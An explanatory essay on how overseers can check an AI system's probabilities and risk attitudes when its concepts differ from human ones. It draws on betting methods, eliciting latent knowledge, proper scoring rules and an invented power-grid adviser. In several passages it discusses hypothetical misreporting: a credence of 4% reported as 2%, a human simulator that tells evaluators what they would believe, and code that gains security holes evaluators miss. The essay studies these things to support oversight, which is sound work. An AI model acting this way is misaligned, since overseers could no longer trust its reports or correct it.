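# Checking how AI systems judge uncertainty and risk when their concepts differ from ours

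## What there is to check, and how differing concepts get in the way

The people or bodies that oversee an AI system have to check how it judges uncertainty and risk, meaning what probabilities it assigns to events and how cautiously it acts on them. A weather forecast is easy to check because the forecaster and the public mean the same thing by "rain", and everyone knows by the next evening whether it fell. Checking is harder when the system knows more than its overseers, when the events are rare, or when the system uses categories that its overseers lack. AI safety researchers call such a difference in categories an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and kinds an agent uses to describe the world.

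### A refusal and a 2% chance

In an invented example, a storm knocks a transmission line out of a regional power grid. Crews repair it by evening, and the engineers ask their AI adviser whether to reconnect it. The adviser recommends against it, estimating a 2% chance of a chain of failures if the line is reconnected before morning. When the engineers ask what sort of chain, it can only describe something like a cascade that builds up between two parts of the grid. Waiting until morning would cost the operator $1 million in replacement power. The engineers estimate that a cascade, as they understand the word, would cost $40 million. A 2% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $800,000, which is less than the cost of waiting, so an overseer who goes by expected cost would reconnect the line.

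Before overruling the adviser, the overseer has three things to check: which event the 2% refers to, whether 2% is the right probability for that event, and whether refusing is the right response to a 2% chance of it. The overseer can easily confuse a mistake about one of these with a mistake about another.

Suppose the adviser's event includes damage to large transformers, which the engineers have left out, and the true cost is $80 million. The average loss from reconnecting is then $1.6 million, and the adviser is right to refuse. The engineers will still think it too cautious, and may retrain it to take more risks, correcting a fault it doesn't have. Or suppose the engineers have the event and its cost right, but the adviser believes the probability is 4% and reports 2%. The average loss is again $1.6 million, and the misreport also looks like excessive caution. An adviser that reports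 its probability faithfully but dislikes large losses would also report 2% and refuse. An overseer who wrongly assumes that this last adviser goes by average losses will conclude that it must believe the probability is above 2.5%, the point at which the two costs balance, and will accuse it of hiding something.

Confusion about the event can also make a good probability look bad. Suppose the engineers have logs of 1,000 similar reconnections, and a cascade followed two of them. That is 0.2%, so the adviser's 2% looks ten times too high. But the adviser's category may also include twelve local outages and six voltage swings that died out by themselves, which the engineers never grouped with cascades. In that case, there were twenty events in 1,000 reconnections, and 2% was right. The refusal becomes harder to justify, though, because the expected loss from a cascade is only 0.2% of $40 million,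 or $80,000, plus whatever the small outages cost.

### Credence, calibration and attitudes to risk

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it actually assigns to that claim, whether or not it reports it. It is unsettled whether language models have credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who ascribe credences to models mean it literally, and that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them reliably. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which give what the system itself considers most probable. The same distinction applies to reported probabilities. An adviser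 whose credence is 4% but who reports 2% is not being honest, even if 2% is the better figure.

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a system that looks for disease in retinal scans. If it is calibrated, disease appears in half of the scans to which it gives a 50% chance of disease, and in 80% of those to which it gives an 80% chance. Calibration is therefore a property of many forecasts taken together, and a single evening on the grid can neither confirm nor refute a 2% forecast. Formulas for scoring forecasts against outcomes also need many cases. A good record in testing does not guarantee a good one later. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained in San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. A grid adviser whose record comes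 from years of mild winters is in much the same position on the night of an unusual storm.

The remaining terms concern how an agent acts, for example when it chooses between a sure $40 and a fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $50 on average, so someone who takes the $40 gives up an average of $10 to avoid the uncertainty. This preference for a sure amount over a gamble with a higher average payoff is called risk aversion. Someone who cares only about averages flips the coin, and someone who would flip it even if the sure amount were $60 is risk-seeking. An agent's risk attitude is how it trades the average size of a payoff against its spread, given its credences.

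An AI system's attitude to risk has to be judged given its credences. Suppose a person can take $40 for certain or flip a coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. If she suspects the coin is loaded and puts heads at 35%, she expects only $35 from the flip, so she takes the $40 without being risk-averse. Someone who sees only her choice cannot tell her from a person who is risk-averse.

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and it need not be proportional to money. A traveller who needs $40 for the last train home might assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 0.7 to $40 and 1 to $100. A coin flip between $100 and nothing then has an average utility of 0.5 for her, so she prefers a sure $40. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent maximises average utility, and risk aversion about money arises because each further dollar adds less utility. Experimenters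 estimate the strength of this aversion from choices across a series of gambles.

A log of outcomes can show whether a system's probabilities are right, but not whether its attitude to risk is. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats risk attitudes as a neglected part of alignment. People's attitudes to risk vary a great deal, and a system's user, its developer and the public all have a stake in how boldly it acts. A reckless system can, for example, expose its developer to legal and moral liability. On the grid, the operator who pays for replacement power and the hospital that the line supplies might agree about the event and the 2% but still want different answers.

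### What kind of thing is under examination

The adviser could well be a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the network predicts the next piece of a text well, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. As the network processes a text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, at every layer and for every position in the text. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations at one layer and position as the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. Any region of that space marks a possible distinction, but most regions are arbitrary, and only those that the network stably tracks and uses in its computation count as representing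 something. Many models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

Anyone can read the chain of thought, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that when a model's concepts do not match human ones, its written reasoning may substitute the nearest human concept and so misdescribe what the model computed. The phrase "something like a cascade" may be such a substitute.

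An ideal instrument would identify an AI's beliefs without relying on words. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets researchers the goal of building a "thought logging" system, which would take the details of an AI's workings as input and list its beliefs and other attitudes over time. Such a log would show which event the adviser has in mind and what credence it gives that event. Researchers would still have to judge whether the credence is right and whether refusing is wise. Chalmers notes that nobody has anything like this even for human beings, except in piecemeal form.

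### Three degrees of ontology mismatch

In the mildest kind of mismatch, the AI draws finer distinctions than people do. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), where English has one. A translator into English loses detail without saying anything false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a diamond in a guarded vault. A person tracks only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The AI tracks what is at every point in space. To translate, one searches those points for the diamond and sees which of the human options its location falls under.

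Each fine state belongs to exactly one coarse state, so the probability of a coarse state is the sum of the probabilities of its fine states. If the adviser distinguishes five sorts of cascade and its 2% is for one of them, the probability of a cascade in the engineers' sense is at least 2% and may be several times that. Engineers who know about the split can ask for the sum, but others will mistake the 2% for the probability of any cascade.

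Categories that cut across ours are harder to translate. Pierucci and colleagues cite Jorge Luis Borges's fictional taxonomy of animals, whose headings seem arbitrary to anyone used to another system. Some members of the AI's category fall under one human heading and some under another, so adding up the AI's probabilities won't give ours. For such cases, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes mapping each state in one ontology to a probability distribution over the states of the other. The adviser's category from the logs above would map to "cascade" with probability 0.1, "local outage" with 0.6 and "nothing much" with 0.3. Its 2% then adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a cascade, 1.2 points to that of a local outage and 0.6 to that of an uneventful night. The engineers can evaluate an event in this category by averaging their own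 utilities over that distribution.

Under De Blanc's test, a translation between ontologies is good if it preserves predictions. The tester translates a state into the other ontology, predicts there what an action will do, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the one made directly. But to build such a translation for a real system, someone has to recognise members of the AI's categories when they occur.

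In the most extreme case, the AI has a concept for which people have no word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point to move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled expert players, and AlphaGo won. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may reflect a general pattern that no human player had thought of, and nobody has yet worked out what it is. A missing word need not be a lasting obstacle, since people coin words and learn new ideas all the time.

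Pierucci and colleagues consider the more troubling possibility that an AI system draws a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. They treat locating such a distinction and explaining what it means as separate tasks. Engineers might find a pattern of activations that rises before each of the adviser's refusals, suppress it, and see the refusals stop, all without knowing what the pattern represents.

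The AI may also lack a concept that its developers use. Friedl and colleagues assume for their proofs that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, and then ask what an honest answer would be when a question matches nothing in the answerer's model of the world. If the engineers ask for the probability of a "cascade" and the adviser has no such category, it will probably produce a number anyway. Rudner and Toner describe a crude version of this problem in a program that reads handwritten digits. If the program is shown a squashed insect, it must still divide its probability among the ten digits, because it cannot answer "none of the above".

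It is plausible that an adviser could describe an event only roughly. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one language model can convey 1,200 concepts to another in words. One model sorted texts by a concept, and a second looked at the sorted texts and wrote down the rule it inferred. The first model then applied that rule to new texts, and the researchers compared the two sortings. Concepts that rest on a local pattern, such as a joke that ends with a surprise, came through well. Others, such as "comic voice", seemed to reach a limit that neither larger models nor optimised descriptions could raise. People agreed moderately or strongly with one another on 76% of the concepts the models failed to convey, so how well words convey a concept depends on who is using them. The experiment did not test whether a model can explain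 itself to a person, which is the case that matters to the engineers.

### How far present models differ from people

Researchers disagree about how far today's models depart from human concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that two agents can agree on every prediction and still use different concepts internally, but they think concepts largely coincide in practice. Their evidence is that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers keep finding recognisable human concepts in neural networks. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports their view, finding that representations learned from text alone predict human judgements and align with brain activity.

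Pierucci and colleagues are wary of such findings because most methods search the network for a concept people already have, and so would find familiar concepts whatever else was there. The criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence that alien concepts exist, which the paper calls an open empirical question.

Direct comparisons between models and people give mixed results. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, grouped 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments by their representations in more than forty models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups from the models' best layers scored about 0.55 against the human categories. The models did much worse on which members people find typical (a robin is a better example of a bird than a bat is). Most correlations with human typicality ratings were below 0.2. The method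 needs access to a model's internals, so the study left out closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including the closed systems Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They asked each model to list whatever came to mind for abstract words and sorted the answers by type. The best model's profile of answer types correlated with the human one at about 0.37, whereas the profiles of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models offered more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. When the models instead rated nouns on fourteen given dimensions, such as emotion or morality, the best one reached about 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better.

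That contrast is a problem for an overseer, because a model may handle human categories almost as people do when asked about them but not rely on them otherwise. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, so a second model may be unreliable for interpreting the first.

A measured difference between a model's concepts and ours isn't necessarily strange. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), a language model's answers departed from the human pattern on 23 of 25 normatively sensitive concepts, but on 22 of those, its answers were closer on average to any given person's than people's answers were to each other's. The model's answers were near the human average but didn't reflect how much people vary.

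Nobody knows whether models' concepts will move closer to ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines do things that no person can, and they reject the view that scale will continue to close it, as it has seemed to do so far. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where a model's concepts are not finer or coarser versions of human ones. They add that it may become unclear whether a model's words explain its own beliefs or predict what a person would say. Researchers also disagree about whether models converge on each other's representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds mainly local agreement, while *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) holds that the question of global agreement is still open.

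### The kinds of evidence

An overseer can start checking before that dispute ends. Several kinds of evidence bear on the event, the probability and the response, and each is useful for different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Theoretical results | What can behaviour reveal in principle, however much of it an overseer sees? |
| Records of outcomes | Do events to which a model assigns 2% happen about one time in fifty? |
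| Consistency tests | Can the model's probabilities all be right together? |
| Choices between gambles | How much average payoff does the model give up for safety? |
| Tests at high stakes and in long tasks | Does caution in small, single choices carry over to large ones and to work with many steps? |
| Studies of internal activity | Do the activations hold a credence that differs from the stated one? |
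| Translation of unfamiliar concepts | Which event, in human terms, does the model's category pick out? |
| Models' self-reports | Do a model's statements about its confidence and caution fit its conduct? |
| Experiments with human judges | Can people tell a model's good judgements from its bad ones, and what helps them? |

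## What behaviour can and cannot reveal in principle

An overseer has to infer an AI system's credences and risk attitude from its actions and answers. In the twentieth century, philosophers and statisticians worked out how to do this for a perfectly consistent agent, but their methods rest on assumptions that an AI system may not satisfy.

### Measuring belief with bets

What a person will pay for a bet on rain depends on both her credence in rain and how much she wants the money, so the price alone isn't enough to measure her credence. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey showed how to separate the two. He begins with a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If she doesn't mind whether she wins $100 on heads and nothing on tails or the other way round, her credence in heads must be one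 half.

An observer can then use the coin to measure her utilities, with nothing set at 0 and $100 at 1. If she values a flip between $100 and nothing as much as a sure $40, then $40 has a utility of 0.5. If she values a flip between $40 and nothing at $18, then $18 has a utility of 0.25. If she also values a bet that pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise at $18, her credence in rain is 0.25. An observer who ignored her utilities and divided $18 by $100 would wrongly put her credence at 0.18.

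The American statistician Leonard Savage gave a more general theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As Keeling and Street summarise it, an agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if her preferences obey certain axioms, she chooses as though maximising average utility. Her preferences then determine exactly one set of credences, and determine her utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. One axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same outcome whenever it stays dry, that shared outcome does not affect which act she prefers.

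An overseer could use this approach on the grid adviser without knowing its risk attitude. She offers it a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if reconnecting the line leads to a cascade, and the other pays if a lottery ticket wins. She raises the ticket's chance of winning until the adviser switches to the ticket. Because the prize is the same, a dislike of risk favours neither bet, and the chance at which the adviser switches is its credence that reconnecting would lead to a cascade. An adviser that believed 4% but reported 2% would switch at 4%, revealing the false report, provided it wanted the prize more than it wanted to mislead her.

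The method gives the wrong credence if the prize is worth more to the adviser in one event than in the other. Suppose the adviser's credence in a cascade is 2%, but money is worth twice as much to it after a cascade, when there are repairs to pay for. It will then switch to the lottery ticket only when the ticket's chance of winning reaches about 3.9%, and the overseer will mistake that figure for the adviser's credence.

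The two sides must also describe the bets in the same way, and this is where differing concepts cause the most trouble. Savage's theory starts from a list of states and outcomes, and an experimenter can apply it only if the agent divides up the possibilities as she does. In the logs from the earlier example, the engineers counted two cascades in 1,000 reconnections, while the adviser's category included twenty events. If the engineers offer the adviser a bet on "a cascade", it switches at 2%. Its choices break none of the axioms, so the engineers conclude that it overestimates the danger tenfold. Settling the bets would eventually show that something was wrong, because the engineers would pay out about twice in 1,000 reconnections and the adviser would expect twenty payments. But the adviser might conclude that the engineers were failing to pay what they owed, and not that the two sides meant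 different things by "a cascade".

### Dislike of risk or doubt about the prize

An agent that doubts it will be paid can appear risk-averse, like the person who suspected a loaded coin. If an agent values a fair coin flip for $100 exactly as much as a sure $40, then $40 is its certainty equivalent for the flip.

Perhaps the agent trusts the offer and is risk-averse. A common model of this is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a risk attitude that stays the same however rich the agent is. The utility of gaining x dollars is then 1 − e^(−ax), and a larger coefficient a means more aversion. The certainty equivalent c of a fair flip for x dollars satisfies

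1 − e^(−ac) = ½ (1 − e^(−ax)).

With c = 40 and x = 100, a is about 0.0082. But the agent might instead be risk-neutral, caring only about the average payoff, and believe it has only a 40% chance of getting the money. For example, it could give heads a 50% chance and expect the experimenter to pay 80% of wins.

A larger prize separates the two explanations.

| Prize on a fair flip | Value to the risk-averse agent | Value to the risk-neutral agent at 40% | Chance of getting the prize at which a risk-neutral agent matches the risk-averse one |
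|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 | $40 | 40% |
| $200 | $63 | $80 | 31% |
| $1,000 | $84 | $400 | 8.4% |
| $10,000 | $84 | $4,000 | 0.84% |

The risk-averse agent's value stops rising at about $84, however large the prize gets. But the test fails if the agent also doubts that large prizes will be paid. A risk-neutral agent that sees an 8.4% chance of getting the $1,000 also values that flip at $84. The last column shows how its doubt would have to grow with the prize for its values to match the risk-averse agent's throughout. Such doubts would be reasonable, since few experimenters pay out $10,000 on a coin toss.

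The test also depends on the agent having CARA utility. A different risk-averse agent, whose utility is the amount won raised to the power 0.756, values every fair flip at 40% of the prize. It would value the $1,000 flip at $400, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the agent was risk-neutral and distrustful.

She could offer a plain promise of $100, with no coin involved. A risk-averse agent that trusts her will value the promise at $100, while a risk-neutral agent that expects her to pay four times in five will value it at $80 in cash. This test works if the agent doubts promises and gambles to the same degree, which is another assumption. In general, an agent that maximises average utility multiplies its credence in each outcome by the utility of that outcome, and its choices depend only on the product. An observer, such as a researcher offering gambles to a language model,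 therefore has to assume something about one factor to separate it from the other.

### Agents that may not be rational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption made so far that the agent pursues its goals consistently. They write about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies equally to people who watch a machine. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and has to work out the reward function and the planner from that.

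Any reward function fits the behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. The grid adviser's refusals could equally come from a system that wants to prevent blackouts and plans well, one that wants blackouts but always picks the action worst for that aim, or one that wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses. Further observation can't help, because the observer already knows all of the system's behaviour.

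Scientists faced with rival explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour must together contain enough information to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fixed list of responses is barely more complex than that minimum. Reversing both the goal and the planning adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the explanation that the system wants blackouts and plans perversely is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to prevent them and plans well.

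The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the fixed list, because it has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the reasonable explanation is longer as a conjecture. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could devise a language in which the right explanation has the shortest code.

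An overseer who only wants to predict the adviser doesn't need to choose between the rival explanations, because they predict the same behaviour. The choice matters when somebody acts on the inferred goal, for example by building a successor that pursues it more competently. The loss can then be large, because for any course of action there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much value as the worst possible course would.

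Yet people attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. But the agreement is incomplete. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people violate the sure-thing principle, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Assumptions that work fairly well between people may fit an AI system with unfamiliar concepts much worse.

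### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues explain in their 2021 report why it is hard to learn what an AI system knows by asking it instead of interpreting its choices. The problem, which they call eliciting latent knowledge, is to find a way of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its overseers can't check. The natural method is to ask questions whose answers people know and reward the AI for answering correctly. In the earlier example of a diamond in a guarded vault, people look at the camera footage and say whether the diamond is there.

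Two very different systems would do perfectly in this training. An honest reporter answers from its own model of the vault. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as the people judge correctly, both systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards. But if a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

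Harder training cases help only if people can label them correctly. If people mislabel a case, the training penalises honest answers and rewards simulating human judgement. A human simulator in charge of the grid would give the engineers the same probability of a cascade that they would have estimated themselves, so its answers would seem sensible to them.

### A theorem about honest answers

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem that formalises this worry. They represent the AI's surroundings as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, one is the AI's answer, and one is the reward.

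Their main illustration is an AI weather reporter. It reads reports that contain the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about these measurements. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make a good guess, but the developers' feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

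The AI must also cope with changed conditions. If it moves to hotter countries, temperatures that averaged 10°C may average 20°C. If the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a capable reporter that learns of the fault will estimate the wind from the other measurements instead of repeating the reading. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its goal under every such change.

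One encouraging result from their work is that an AI's honest answers are also true if the AI is capable enough and its observations settle the answer. Rewarding truth would then reward honesty, as long as the people giving the rewards could always recognise the truth.

Evaluators usually can't ensure through training that an AI won't learn to simulate them. If they make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluators, because that earns the most reward. Random mistakes do less harm, since the AI can't learn to reproduce them. The main theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluators make no mistakes during training. Even then, training may produce a simulator if the evaluators would err in any situation outside training and the training procedure has no preference among equally capable agents.

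The proof compares the goal of saying what is most probably true with the goal of saying what the evaluator believes. Throughout training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent with either goal is fully capable and earns full reward. The best answers differ when the evaluator errs. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained on a human engineer's labels to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the AI could have learned to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct. The difference would appear only when someone showed it code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

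The theorem also assumes that every question refers unambiguously to one of the shared variables, so it does not cover ontology mismatch. This makes the negative result more worrying, because a training method that worked for every system would also have to work for systems that share our concepts. The encouraging result about honesty and truth is not guaranteed to hold when concepts differ.

The theorem also concerns flat assertions such as "the sun was shining" and does not directly cover reported probabilities. The argument probably carries over to probabilities that people grade by their own estimates. Forecasters have scoring formulas that reward an honest probability, but Friedl and colleagues point out that these formulas can be applied only once the outcome is known, and that they give an agent a reason to be honest only while somebody is scoring it. An AI in everyday use gets no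 reward for its answers, so training has to make it honest beforehand.

The theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Training procedures may favour one kind of system over another, though nobody has shown that they favour honest ones. Developers can also find ways to check more questions. Astronomers, for example, inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle confirmed it by telescope in 1846. But developers will probably never be able to check every question of interest. Friedl and colleagues also prove their result only for training that depends solely on the AI's behaviour. Two systems that behave identically can still compute their answers differently, so a method that examines activations, such as probing, might distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator.

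### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Overseers can also try to work out where their own judgement goes wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes gave a good mark when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat the mark as a reward for grasping and train the AI to do that.

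In the mathematical version, a person judges an episode by its features, each of which she likes or dislikes to some degree. The true value of an episode is the amount of each feature present times how much she likes it, summed over all features. Her mark is the same sum, but calculated from the features she believes are present. If researchers know what she believes about each episode, they can solve for her likes and dislikes and then apply them to the features that were really there.

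Lang and Forré illustrate the calculation with a child called Alice, who rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The stories differ in how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction they contain. Four ratings give four equations with four unknowns, and the solution is −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral instruction.

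The calculation fails when the evaluator never notices a feature. In another of their examples, a person rates code and misses a security hole in one piece. If she never notices a hole in any piece, her ratings fit a strong dislike of security holes and a liking for them equally well, and an AI trained on them could learn to add holes. Adding one piece in which she does notice a hole is enough to distinguish the two. Suppose she gives valid code a mark of 1 and valid code with a hole she notices a mark of −9. A hole must then be worth −10 to her, so the researchers can correct her mark for the piece with the unnoticed hole from 1 to −9.

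More generally, the ambiguity consists of every difference in the value of episodes that would leave all her marks unchanged. It disappears if researchers can write the true features of every possible episode as a weighted sum of the feature lists she perceives in the cases she marks. This condition can hold even if she misjudges many cases, but only if, for each fault that can occur, she sometimes believes she sees it.

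Researchers don't have a list of everything a human evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré show that researchers may not need one if the AI's features translate linearly into hers, meaning that each of her features is a weighted sum of the AI's. The earlier division of the adviser's category into 0.1 "cascade", 0.6 "local outage" and 0.3 "nothing much" has this form. The translation must turn the AI's description of what happened into the human one, and a model of the evaluator's beliefs, written in the AI's features, into her actual beliefs. If it does both and no ambiguity is left in the AI's features, researchers can recover her values without writing the translation down.

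In practice, they suggest using the activations of a capable language model as the features. To represent what the evaluator believes, they suggest either telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model can imitate a person in its output without representing the world as that person does. The method also needs a good simulation of the human evaluator. Honest reporting has to avoid such simulation, but here the researchers know which answers come from it.

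The method recovers what people value, in terms of features they already care about. It doesn't reveal the AI's own credences. If the adviser has found a danger that none of the engineers' features cover, that danger has no effect on the result.

### Whether there are credences to find

All these methods look for a credence, but philosophers disagree about what a credence is. On the behaviourist view, which Keeling and Street trace to Savage, it is a number that summarises a pattern of choices. If a risk-averse agent and a distrustful one would make all the same choices, then on this view there is no further fact about which one the overseer is dealing with. On the mentalist view, a credence is a real state that helps to cause behaviour, so there is a fact about which agent it is, even when the overseer can't tell from its choices.

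Keeling and Street argue that researchers who study language models mean credences in the mentalist sense. Behaviourists would cite consistent choices as evidence, whereas these researchers ask a model how confident it is, count how often it repeats an answer, or read off the probability it gives the word "True". Keeling and Street doubt these methods partly because a model picks each next word at random according to weights, which users can change through a setting called temperature. If a model gives one answer 75% of the time and another 25% at the standard setting of 1, the split becomes 90 to 10 at a setting of 0.5, and about 63 to 37 at a setting of 2. The model hasn't changed, so these frequencies can't all be its credence.

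Nobody has explained why frequencies at the standard setting should match what the model believes. That setting may be the right one to use, because it is typically used in training, but a probability for the next word isn't obviously a probability that some claim is true.

Keeling and Street also consider the argument that credences best explain what models can do, such as finding their way around an environment described in text. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Probes can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but Keeling and Street reply that this needn't mean the model believes the statement. If a model had something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could succeed by detecting those desires.

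Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein are more willing to treat this as a question that experiments could settle. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, it should give coherent values to related claims, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. The last condition is important for the grid adviser. A researcher might find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a 4% chance of a cascade, but if changing that pattern had no effect on the adviser's answers or refusals, it would not represent the credence the adviser acts on.

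## Scoring probabilities against what happens

An overseer can compare a forecaster's probabilities with what later happens without understanding the concepts behind the forecasts or deciding whether a language model has degrees of belief. She needs the forecasts, the outcomes, and a formula that turns the two into a score.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now the standard formula. If q is the forecast and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the penalty for one forecast is (q − y)². The Brier score is the average penalty over many forecasts, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Perfect forecasts score 0, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives 0.25 as the baseline for someone who says 50% every time.

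Suppose a forecaster's credence in an event is p and it reports q. The penalty it expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reported probability, q, affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. A forecaster therefore minimizes its average penalty by reporting its credence. Statisticians call any formula with this property a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking formulas lack it. For example, if the penalty were the distance between q and y, a forecaster with a credence of 70% would minimize its average penalty by reporting 100%.

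The incentive to report honestly is weak for small probabilities. If the grid adviser believes the probability is 4% but reports 2%, its expected penalty rises only from 0.0384 to 0.0388. Even if 4% is the true frequency, the overseer would need about 1,500 cases before the difference in average penalty reached twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. The proof also assumes that the forecaster minimises only its average penalty. A forecaster that gives extra weight to large penalties would shade its reports towards 50% to limit the worst case.

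Expected calibration error measures only whether stated probabilities match frequencies. The tester sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 600 questions with 90% confidence and gets 480 right, and answers 400 with 60% confidence and gets 240 right. The first group has a gap of 10 percentage points and the second has none. Since the first group contains 0.6 of the questions, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06. The result depends on the grouping, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one group cancel out.

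### What a finer concept is worth

Suppose that half of all the cases on a grid fail 1% of the time and the other half fail 19% of the time. A forecaster who can't tell them apart says 10% throughout. One case in ten does fail, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. A second forecaster can tell the two halves apart and says 1% or 19%. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is

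½(0.01 × 0.99) + ½(0.19 × 0.81) ≈ 0.082.

The improvement of 0.0081 is the square of 0.09, the distance between each half's failure rate and the overall 10%. Statisticians call this component of the score "resolution". Calibration error doesn't measure resolution, so anyone can get a calibration error of zero by quoting the overall rate for every case. The Brier score measures both calibration and resolution. The second forecaster's lead would typically reach twice its standard error after about 160 cases.

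This works even if nobody can name the difference between the halves. The second forecaster might be an AI that relies on a pattern in the current that no engineer has noticed. The engineers can still see that the cases it marks 19% fail nineteen times as often as the ones it marks 1%, and can treat the riskier cases with more care. But they and the AI must agree on what counts as a failure, because people can't score a prediction until they have defined the event it predicts.

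### Getting a probability out of a language model

Unlike a weather model, which is designed to produce numbers, a language model produces text. Researchers mostly get probabilities from it by asking it to state its confidence, reading its output probabilities (those the network gives to particular words), or asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary. Keeling and Street doubt that these three methods measure belief.

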